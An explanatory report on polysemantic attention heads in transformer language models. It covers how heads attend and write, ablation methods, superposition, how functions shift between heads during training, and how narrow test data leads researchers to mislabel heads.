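# Polysemantic attention heads: when one head performs different functions on different kinds of text

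## What an attention head does and what makes it polysemantic

An attention head is a small component of a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another. One head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, helps the model continue "14- and" with "15". The same head also helps it continue "Medical Research Council Technology (" with "MR", the start of an abbreviation.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found examples of a Pythia head both counting and abbreviating in a random sample of ordinary text. Researchers call a head that does two such largely unrelated things polysemantic, meaning that it has several meanings, while a monosemantic head has only one. Polysemantic heads make it harder to describe a model part by part. A researcher who had seen the Pythia head process only lists of numbers would call it a counting head and would not expect it to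 abbreviate.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability" (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, *HeadVis*, 2026).

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing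 itself but lets later components read what earlier ones have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. Attention layers "conditionally move" information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. A head's name usually gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counting from zero, so the Pythia head above is 12.0.

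### Where a head attends and what it writes

At every position, a head first multiplies the residual stream $x$ by three matrices of learned weights to get three shorter vectors: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. Each is often 64 or 128 numbers long. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values contain the information it takes from them.

Take a destination token at position $i$, the place where the head will write, and a source token at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself), the place it might read from. The head multiplies the destination's query by the source's key, number by number, and sums the results. The sum is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax then turns the scores for all available sources into weights, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and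 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights at each destination always sum to one, and together they make up the head's attention pattern, $A$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_w)}$$

(In practice most models first divide the scores by the square root of the key's length.) A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts values back to the size of the residual stream. The head's output at position $i$ is then

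$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Each term $W_O W_V x_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to source token $j$. The head's actual output is the average of these terms, weighted by attention.

The query and key matrices appear only in the first formula, and the value and output matrices only in the second. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it writes. To justify the split, they suggest running a model twice, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Where a head attends depends on both the source and the destination, but what it writes from a given source depends only on that source, so two destinations that attend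 equally to the same source receive the same thing from it.

### Four behaviours

A behaviour here means a regular pattern in where a head attends and what it writes. Four behaviours recur throughout the research on polysemantic heads.

The simplest function an attention head performs is previous-token attention. In "The cat sat", the head attends from "sat" to "cat" and adds information about "cat" to the model's representation of "sat".

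After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to the first "sat" and raises the logit for "sat". More generally, after "A B ... A", it attends to B and predicts B again. This requires two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer stores, at the position of "sat", the information that the preceding token was "cat". The induction head's query at the second "cat" then matches that information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an induction head as one that meets two conditions on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make this a strict test because familiar phrases from the training data can't help.

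A head performs succession when it attends to an item in an ordered series, such as "Monday", and raises the logit of the next one, "Tuesday". To test for this in the weights, Gould and colleagues pass a token through the model's first MLP layer and the head's OV circuit, then check whether the next item in the series scores higher than every other item in it. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens in eight series, including numbers, months and letters. The test leaves out the QK circuit, so a head can pass regardless of what it attends to in real text.

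In the last behaviour, the head does almost nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still attend somewhere, most often to the first token of the text, which is usually a special marker. An induction head does this when the current word has not appeared before. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the opening marker otherwise. In the paper's example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream except after an apostrophe.

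Such resting is common. In a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80% of attention goes to the first token. Barbero and colleagues argue that models need a resting place because too much mixing between positions would blur them together. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had also removed the opening marker. Describing resting as "doing nothing" may be slightly too strong, though. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, cites recent analysis in which the first token carries structured, global information that affects the output.

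### Ablation

An attention pattern shows where a head reads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments that count against inferring the head's job from that pattern. In some, researchers swapped in drastically different attention patterns and got the same predictions. In others, removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little.

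In a more recent example, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened Pythia 1B for heads that attend from the latest item in a series to that same item, the pattern expected of successor heads. The top candidate, head 3.5, put 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on the item itself. It scored well because it put so little attention on any other token.

Ablation is the more direct test. The researcher replaces a head's output with a neutral value, runs the model again, and measures how much worse its predictions get. The hard part is choosing the neutral value. Zero is the obvious choice, but it could also be the head's average output or its output on other, randomly chosen text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that any replacement can worsen predictions in two ways. It deletes the information the head was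 supplying, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but it can also insert false information that later layers then use.

To reduce the second kind of damage, Li and Janson searched for the constant that hurts the model least. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as the average output. So most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task came from the false information.

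Ablation can also understate a head's importance. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change almost nothing, as Kadem and Zheng note. Ablating a head that is vital for one token in every ten thousand will also hardly change an average taken over all tokens. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing, and it makes sense to ablate a head with several jobs separately on the text where each job comes up.

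### When a head counts as polysemantic

Published definitions of polysemanticity differ slightly. Gould and colleagues call a component "interpretably polysemantic" if it performs multiple distinct functions that people can interpret. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) refers to "multiple unrelated roles", and Luger and colleagues describe a single head implementing several unrelated behaviours. The strictest and most useful interpretation counts only behaviours that affect the model's predictions. In this report, a function is a behaviour of this kind, and a polysemantic head is one with two or more unrelated functions. People often confuse two weaker claims with the claim that a head is polysemantic in this sense.

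Every head's attention pattern varies with the input, because queries and keys come from the text, so this variation alone doesn't make a head polysemantic. An induction head attends to "sat" in one passage and to a surname in the next while following a single rule. Even a dramatic change between kinds of text need not mean a second function. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studied head 16.25 of Llama 2-7B on computer code from GitHub and on Wikipedia articles. The head attended mainly to the first token on the articles but not on the code. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on the articles. This is good evidence that the head does something for code, but no evidence that it does something else for prose. It also doesn't show whether the head has one function or several within code.

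The other weaker claim is that the head has several behaviours. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B has two, and Barbero and colleagues compare it to an "if-else" statement. But one of these behaviours is writing as little as possible, so this is evidence of only one function. A head could also consistently attend to something and write a sizeable vector that no later component uses, which would be a behaviour but not a function.

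To count as polysemantic, a head must have unrelated behaviours that each affect the model's predictions. Ablation can show whether each behaviour affects predictions, but deciding whether they are unrelated takes judgement, because two behaviours that look different may follow the same rule. Olsson and colleagues report that heads which copy repeated sequences word for word also seem to complete looser patterns, in which the earlier passage only resembles the current one. Someone who had seen only one example of each might list two functions, when "continue as the similar passage did" covers both. A reasonable working test is whether a single description predicts both behaviours and still rules out others. "Predicts the next token from earlier tokens" fails this test because it fits any behaviour.

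The head may also be the wrong unit to ask about. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function can be spread over several heads, just as one head can take part in several functions, and that a head which makes no sense by itself could be a case of either. (Superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has units to hold them, is a related but separate matter.)

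Keeping these claims apart matters because nobody can test a head on all the text a model will meet, so a label such as "induction head" is partly a prediction about untested text. A second function undermines that prediction on any text that brings the function out, whereas a varying attention pattern does not, because a good label describes how the pattern will vary. After reviewing earlier work and their own, Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on text in general "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

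The error matters in practice when people alter models. Kadem and Zheng describe work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected heads, but this affects everything those heads do. Switching off head 12.0 to stop Pythia-1.4B from counting would also make the model worse at abbreviations, and a test containing only number lists would not detect the decline.

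## How one set of weights can perform several functions

Pythia's head 12.0 uses the same four matrices to continue a numbered list and to begin an abbreviation. The matrices don't change after training, so the text must determine which function the head performs.

### A toy head with two functions

Researchers often describe the residual stream at a position as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction that stands for some property of the text, such as "the current token is 'in'" or "this token is a month". Suppose the destination contains features $u_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the source contains features $u_b$ with strengths $g_b$. The attention score before the softmax is then

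$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, M_{ab}, \qquad M_{ab} = (W_Q u_a) \cdot (W_K u_b)$$

Each $M_{ab}$ measures how well one destination feature matches one source feature, and depends only on the weights. The feature strengths depend on the text, and a pair contributes to the score only when both of its features are present, so a head can hold many matches that have no effect on most text. Luger and colleagues use this sum to explain individual attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5 by listing the feature pairs that contribute most.

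Suppose a toy head with two such matches processes text that begins "It snowed in Oxford all March". An earlier head has marked "Oxford" as coming after "in". The induction cue is a second "in", which matches that mark and gives "Oxford" a score of 6. The ordinal cue is a feature indicating that the next word should be a later month, which matches "March" and gives it a score of 6 too. Without its cue, each target scores 0. The first token, "It", always scores 3.

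If we ignore the other words for now, the softmax gives weights proportional to $e^6 \approx 403$, $e^3 \approx 20$ and $e^0 = 1$. With only the induction cue present, "Oxford" gets 403/(403 + 20 + 1), or about 95%, of the attention.

| How the text continues | Cue | "Oxford" | "March" | "It" | Token the head promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because clouds in" | Induction | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | "Oxford" |
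| "and" | Ordinal | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | "April" |
| "because" | Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | Almost nothing |
| ", then rained in" | Both | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | "Oxford" and "April" |

The last column depends on the OV circuit, which is as fixed as the QK circuit. The matrix $W_O W_V$ turns the vector at "Oxford" into one that raises the logit for "Oxford" (copying), and the vector at "March" into one that raises the logit for "April" (incrementing). If full attention to either source would add 4 to the corresponding logit, the head adds about 3.8 when only one cue is present. When both are present, it adds about 2 to each candidate, and other components determine which candidate gets the higher logit.

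What a head writes depends only on the source, so the toy head would promote "April" even if an induction cue had led it to attend to "March" in repeated text. One head can therefore easily copy some tokens and increment others. But it could copy "March" in one passage and increment it in another only if an earlier layer had written something different at "March" in the two passages.

The toy head also attends too weakly to the right token in long documents. Adding 500 irrelevant tokens that each score 0 reduces the induction target's share of attention from 95% to 44%. A real head needs a larger gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens. Scoring the irrelevant ones at −6 would bring the share back to about 95%.

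The constant score for the first token gives the toy head a place to rest its attention, as real heads have. Resting there seems to be better than attending to nearby tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), researchers spread the attention that a head gave to its resting tokens evenly over the last 64 tokens instead. In the layers they tested, this did more damage than switching the head off.

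One of a head's functions could also take priority over another. If the induction target scored 9 instead of 6, it would get 95% of the attention even with the ordinal cue present, and the head would increment only when there was nothing to copy. Luger and colleagues describe this as "attend to A if present, otherwise B", and say they don't know how often real heads do it, because they have studied one source and destination at a time. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* describes a small model with two heads that learned nested if-else rules of this kind. Attention to one token implied that certain other tokens were absent, so the head could write something more specific.

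The number of dimensions in a head's query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, limits how many fully independent matches the head can make. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head can exceed this limit by representing each match as a combination of a few directions, provided the combinations overlap only slightly. A head therefore has ample capacity for two functions.

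### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. People often treat the two as the same thing, largely because of research on neurons, the units of MLP layers. In superposition, a model has more features than dimensions, so some units have to represent more than one feature.

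In neurons, polysemanticity is hard to separate from superposition. A neuron computes a single number, multiplies one fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. If the neuron activates for both poetry and dice, it adds a multiple of the same vector in each case, and later layers need information from elsewhere to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues argue that this information has to come from other neurons, which makes this superposition by definition.

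A head's output can vary in as many independent directions as its value vector has numbers. The toy head writes "promote Oxford" in one direction and "promote April" in another, so a later component can distinguish them from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

Their point about heads follows from the size of the matrices and seems right, but the contrast with neurons is a little too sharp. Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of phrase, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model could do so by combining the neuron's output with what was already in the residual stream. They then trained a model in which the MLP output replaced the residual stream, so that this extra information was not available.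 One neuron in it fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model used the strength of the signal to choose between continuations such as "was" and "acy". Both models were trained to have very sparse activity, which made the second perform much worse, so these may be rare cases, but they show that a neuron can sometimes distinguish two meanings without other neurons.

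If superposition were also present in attention layers, a single behaviour could be spread over several heads, with each head holding fragments of many behaviours. Olah and colleagues built a toy version by generating five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and training a model to reproduce their combined output using only two heads. When each feature's OV circuit was sparse (mostly zeros), the model mixed all five features into the two heads, in a geometric arrangement like those in earlier toy models of superposition. This tended not to happen when the OV circuits were dense. An important limitation is that the model received the five attention patterns ready-made and only had to blend them, whereas a real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys.

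Without superposition, a researcher could in principle replace the toy head with two complete heads, one that copies and one that increments. Otherwise, each piece might be only part of a behaviour, with the rest in other heads.

Nobody has settled whether attention superposition occurs in real models. Anthropic's interpretability team reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025, in notes that it compared to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. A year later, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspect it happens but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into learned parts and finds that most of the query and key parts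 have non-zero weights in every head. This is weak evidence for computation across heads, as the paper says, since a weight can be non-zero without mattering much. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved even in their clearest polysemantic head.

### When several heads share several computations

It is difficult to tell why an attention head in a real language model can't be interpreted, because nobody knows exactly what the model should be computing. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers to predict artificial sequences, which are generated by several independent hidden processes called factors. Theory specifies the correct computation for this task.

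*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such data, generated by five hidden processes that run side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations is assigned a single arbitrary token, so the token itself doesn't show which five symbols it stands for. To predict the next token, a model has to work out that there are separate processes and estimate the state of each.

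Tracking the five processes separately takes only 10 dimensions, while tracking every joint combination of their states would take 242. Shai and colleagues found that small transformers converged on about 10, with each process in its own orthogonal subspace, a set of directions at right angles to those used for the others. Models wide enough for all 242 dimensions converged on a similar solution.

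In the ICML experiment, heads did not always handle one factor each, even though the information was neatly separated. Some heads specialised in a single factor, but in other cases several heads combined to handle one factor, or one head contributed to several.

The reason is that heads add their outputs together. The correct prediction determines what the sum must be for each factor, but many divisions of labour give the same sum. To see how, suppose head 1 gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the one before, and head 2 does the reverse. Let each head's OV circuit multiply what it writes about a factor by some number, which can be negative:

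- For factor A the multipliers are 1 and 0.5, so the total influence is 0.95 from the previous token and 0.55 from the one before.
- For factor B they are 1 and −0.5, so the totals are 0.85 and −0.35.

Both heads serve both factors, and neither attention pattern looks like what either factor needs. The pattern emerges only after weighting each head by what it writes about that factor and adding the results. In this simplified case, the total for factor $n$ is

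$$E^{(n)}_{ij} = \sum_h c^{(n)}_h A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

where $A^{(h)}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ and $c^{(n)}_h$ is its multiplier for that factor. The paper's measure, "effective subspace attention", follows the same principle. It combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into each factor's subspace, and recovers the predicted computation even when the individual patterns are illegible.

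Which arrangement emerged depended on the number of heads available, the course of training, and the "spectrum" of the process that generated the data. The spectrum is a set of numbers (eigenvalues) that describe how the influence of a past token changes with distance. An eigenvalue of 0.6 gives influences of 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22 over successive steps, while −0.6 gives −0.6, 0.36 and −0.22. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head that multiplies everything it reads by one number can't produce alternating signs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that attention layers handle this by summing the outputs of specialised heads. Some factors therefore need more than one head, which leaves fewer heads for the rest.

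The ICML experiment shows that independent computations can share heads without blurring together. The factors sit in separate subspaces, so a head that serves two of them can write to each, and later layers can still read the factors separately, as one would expect from Luger and colleagues' argument. The experiment can't show how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text, where the computations are neither known in advance nor so cleanly independent.

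### How a head's functions change during training

An older study followed heads in a model trained on real text. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. They replaced each head's output with its average, and collected the 1,000 predictions in a sample of training text that suffered most. They then sorted these predictions into four types:

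- induction
- matching pairs, which include brackets and also constructions like "neither ... nor"
- phrases with a gap, such as "prevent ... from"
- common phrases without a gap.

Between step 8,500 and step 50,000 of training, some functions moved from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0.0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By step 50,000, head 1.0 did this instead, though it had shown no sign of it earlier, and head 0.0 predicted "ago" only as the end of a word, as in "Santiago". Head 0.7 at first completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation" and predicted "than" in comparisons. It later supported bracket matching, and head 1.1 took over the comparisons. The two heads that became previous-token heads also completed common phrases at first.

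Some heads became very specialised. Matching pairs made up 98% of the predictions that depended most on head 1.5. Other heads remained mixed. Of the predictions that depended most on head 1.3, 43% were matching pairs and 33% were phrases with a gap. For example, head 1.3 helped to predict the full stops in "N.A.S.A." and "nor" after "neither".

These percentages alone don't show that head 1.3 is polysemantic. Completing "neither ... nor" and completing an abbreviation could both count as finishing a pattern the text has started. Conversely, a head in the common-phrase category could look uniform while memorising hundreds of unrelated phrases. Wang and colleagues also looked only at the predictions that worsened most, so they could have missed functions that help a little on many tokens. There is better evidence that a head's final functions depend partly on its history. Head 0.0 kept "Santiago"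 after losing "years ago", which is hard to explain if training simply assigns each function to the best available head.

### Why heads end up sharing functions

Polysemantic heads are usually explained as a way to save parameters. Each head in GPT-2 Small has about 197,000 weights (four matrices of 768 by 64), so by this reasoning, using one head for two functions instead of two separate heads might save that many.

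If one head performs several functions, that could free up another head for something else. This would help only if the model has more useful functions to learn than heads to put them in. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of heads or parameters, because the designers choose the number of heads before training starts and the model has the same number of parameters however it uses them.

There is some evidence that a shortage of heads leads one head to perform several functions. The number of heads helped determine how the ICML transformers divided their work. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a mathematical study of a much simpler attention model, varied the number of heads from two to eight and found that some heads specialised further when there were more of them. Theory also suggests why extra heads might be valuable. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*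 (2026) notes that a single head can approximate almost any function if it is wide or precise enough and a neural network processes its output. With only a simple linear classifier after it, a single head can't compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The paper also studies sets of tasks that are each easy for one head, and the limits that appear when one head must support them all.

Pruning experiments make scarcity less convincing as the whole explanation. *HydraHead* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers identified a few specialised types of head and could remove most of the others with negligible loss of quality. If a model can do without most of its heads, it is strange that the remaining ones should be short of space. Scarcity could still be part of the explanation, because heads that are dispensable at the end of training may have been useful earlier, and an average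 quality score can hide the loss of rare functions.

Two functions might also share a head because training only weakly favors separating them. The toy head works poorly mainly when both cues appear together and its attention splits. If that happens in one passage in 10,000, separating the functions would improve the model's average predictions very slightly. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues that, for features in general, when two of them rarely occur together, the pressure to separate them can be weaker than the random noise in training. On this account, a head may have two functions because both happened to start developing there, even if sharing has no benefit. This explanation fits the movement of functions between heads in Wang and colleagues' model and the influence of the course of training in the ICML experiment.

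The two explanations lead to different predictions. If scarcity is the main cause, giving a language model more heads of the same size should make its existing heads less polysemantic. If weak pressure is the main cause, extra heads should make little difference, but training on more text where both cues appear together should separate the functions into different heads. Experiments so far support some role for scarcity in small, artificial settings, but they don't establish that it is the main reason real language models have polysemantic heads.

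## How narrow test data gives a head the wrong label

An attention head that performs several functions is easy to mislabel. When researchers call something an induction head, they may mean that it performs induction wherever induction would help, or that induction is most of what it does. The first claim is about the label's reliability, which is how often the head performs the labelled function on text where that function would help. The second is about the label's coverage, which is how much of the head's total effect on the model's predictions comes from that function. Researchers can measure reliability but not coverage with a narrow test set, in which the prompts follow one template or come from one source, and show a single behaviour.

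### A perfect score on half the job

Suppose that removing a head worsens a model's predictions by 100 units over a large sample of ordinary text. Function A accounts for 50 of those units, B for 30 and C for 20. A researcher who has discovered A writes 200 test prompts that require it. The head attends to the expected token in all 200, and ablating it ruins every prediction. Labeling the head "A" therefore fits every test prompt but accounts for only 50% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

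Testing another 2,000 prompts of the same kind would give the same perfect score and still leave half of the head's effect unexplained. Researchers who started from B or C would get equally perfect scores for different labels. Ten examples would almost certainly expose the problem if the researcher drew them from ordinary text, with probability proportional to the head's effect on each. The chance that all ten would show A is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000.

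Narrow tests can still be good tests of reliability. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified induction heads with artificial sequences and then ablated them on ordinary web text. In the open model OLMoE, ablating four such heads did 7.5 times as much damage to the model's top predictions as ablating randomly chosen heads from the same layers. But the experiment measured only positions where induction gives the right answer, so it doesn't show what else those heads do.

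Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, came closer to measuring coverage by testing components on tasks other than the one used to find them. They used five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they found the heads and MLP layers that mattered most on at least half of the examples. Ablating these usually hurt performance on the task much more than ablating random components. However, ablating components found for a different task hurt almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. Tests on a single task could not have revealed this overlap.

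This is stronger evidence about MLP layers than about heads, because only three of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B were heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the first token, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task.

Collecting more kinds of evidence from the same prompts doesn't necessarily prevent a wrong label. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a group of five heads that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, needs to add and subtract clock times. Ablating them damaged predictions on clock-time prompts about four times as much as predictions on any other type of prompt. Restoring the output of the most important one, head 0.0, while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also use the outputs of such heads to identify the kind of problem the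 model was solving.

Head 0.0 seems to carry broad information about the prompt, although it would be natural to conclude that it helps the model choose whether to add or subtract. To test that conclusion, Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied output came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, which suggests that the output is not an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them.

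### One template is not a whole task

A test set can be too narrow even for the task it is named after. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models close brackets in computer code. The prompts all ended in a line such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. The models' vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the researchers treated these as four tasks.

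To score a head, they converted its output at the last position directly into logits. They counted the head as correct if the right bracket token scored at least as high as each of the other three. A head worked for a given number of brackets if it was correct on at least 70% of those prompts. By this definition, 12 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads worked for at least one number, and 11 of the 12 worked for only one:

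| Closing brackets needed | Heads that worked only for this number |
|---|---|
| One | 4 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 2 |
| Four | 1 |

The exception, head 9.10, worked for both one and two.

The 11 heads may not be counting brackets. A head that always gave ")" the highest of the four scores would be correct on every one-bracket prompt and wrong on all the others, so it would look like a perfect bracket-closing head if tested only on one-bracket prompts. Another of Rai and colleagues' measurements makes this more plausible. They counted a head as promoting a token if the token's score was at least half of the head's highest score for any token. By that standard, they found no head or neuron in any of the seven models that reliably promoted a bracket token only when it was the right one.

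A head that works for all four numbers can't be relying on a fixed preference. Head 30.0 of CodeLlama-7B worked for all four with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 96% for the whole model. Every prompt asked the model to print a three-digit number, so this is good evidence that the head is reliable on one template but little evidence that it works on others. The study also doesn't show that any of these heads is polysemantic, because it didn't test for functions unrelated to brackets.

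Changing the template can also change which components matter. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) gave GPT-2 Small 1,000 prompts that tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects, as in "The book on the table" followed by a singular verb. For each prompt, they identified the most important connections between components. The templates fell into two groups, and prompts shared many of these connections within a group but almost none across groups. The researchers saw a similar dependence on templates in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. Because a task can have endless templates, they doubt that anyone can find one complete set of connections for it.

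That may be too pessimistic about individual heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found that GPT-2 Small handles different templates differently, this time for sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, but head 5.9 responded to nearly the same signals whichever name came first.

### The BERT illusion

Real text can be as narrow as a template if it all comes from one source. The best-known example concerns neurons rather than heads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. For a given neuron,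 they read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles. The sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably stopped there.

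Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, but in only 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. First, each dataset covers only a small region of the space of possible sentences, so a neuron's top sentences in each dataset come from different regions. A simple classifier could tell the datasets apart from BERT's representations alone. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40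 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

A control experiment supports the explanation about neighbours. The researchers repeated the test with random directions, each a mixture of all 768 neurons, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

The illusion is different from polysemanticity. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured what activated neuron 221, not how it affected BERT's predictions, so the neuron may have none of the three apparent functions. They also found some meanings that held in all four datasets. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in every dataset as the neuron's activation rose, which is far more than chance would produce. They advise testing every interpretation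 on several datasets.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, replied that drawing examples from mixed sources may avoid the illusion. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they studied heads that activate neurons for predicting particular words. One head helped to predict "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". Their 10,000 prompts came from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. For each of the 50 neuron-head pairs they checked, the top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and for 46 pairs they came from three or more.

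Mixing sources reduces the risk, but Neo and colleagues note that a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text. Their prompts for a given neuron also all led up to the same word, so a head that helps predict "as" could do something unrelated before other words.

### A head that seemed to pair quotation marks

A label can also go wrong if it rests on only half of a head's weights. In 2026, a researcher trained a small transformer to predict Nietzsche's writings one character at a time, and searched its 24 heads for one that copies. The method, which comes from Elhage and colleagues, treats the OV circuit as a map from the token that a head attends to onto the logits it changes. The map's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ show whether it preserves or reverses certain combinations of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that a combination raises its own logits, and a negative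 one means that it lowers them. The copying score adds these up:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(\lambda_k)}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and −1 if every eigenvalue is negative. Re takes the real part, because some eigenvalues are complex. Head 5.0 scored 0.615, and the next highest head scored 0.35.

The researcher then calculated how much attending to each character would raise that character's own logit, after adjusting for vector length. The quotation mark had the highest value, 0.594. This suggested that head 5.0 pairs quotation marks by attending to an opening mark and predicting a closing one.

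For this to work, the head would have to attend to an unclosed quotation mark, and in tests it didn't. It usually attended where an induction head would. When the researcher changed "cat" to "dog" in a test sentence, the head attended to the "o" instead of the "a". When nothing in the sentence repeated, it mostly attended to the first character. The quotation mark was just the character that this induction head would copy most strongly.

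The researcher also considered whether the head closed brackets. Attending to "(" would raise the logit for ")", with a value of 0.556, and attending to ")" would lower the logit for "(". But closing brackets correctly requires tracking which one is still open. In "A (B (C) D", the first bracket is open and the second is already closed, yet the head attended more to the second. In general, it attended to the latest bracket whether or not it needed closing.

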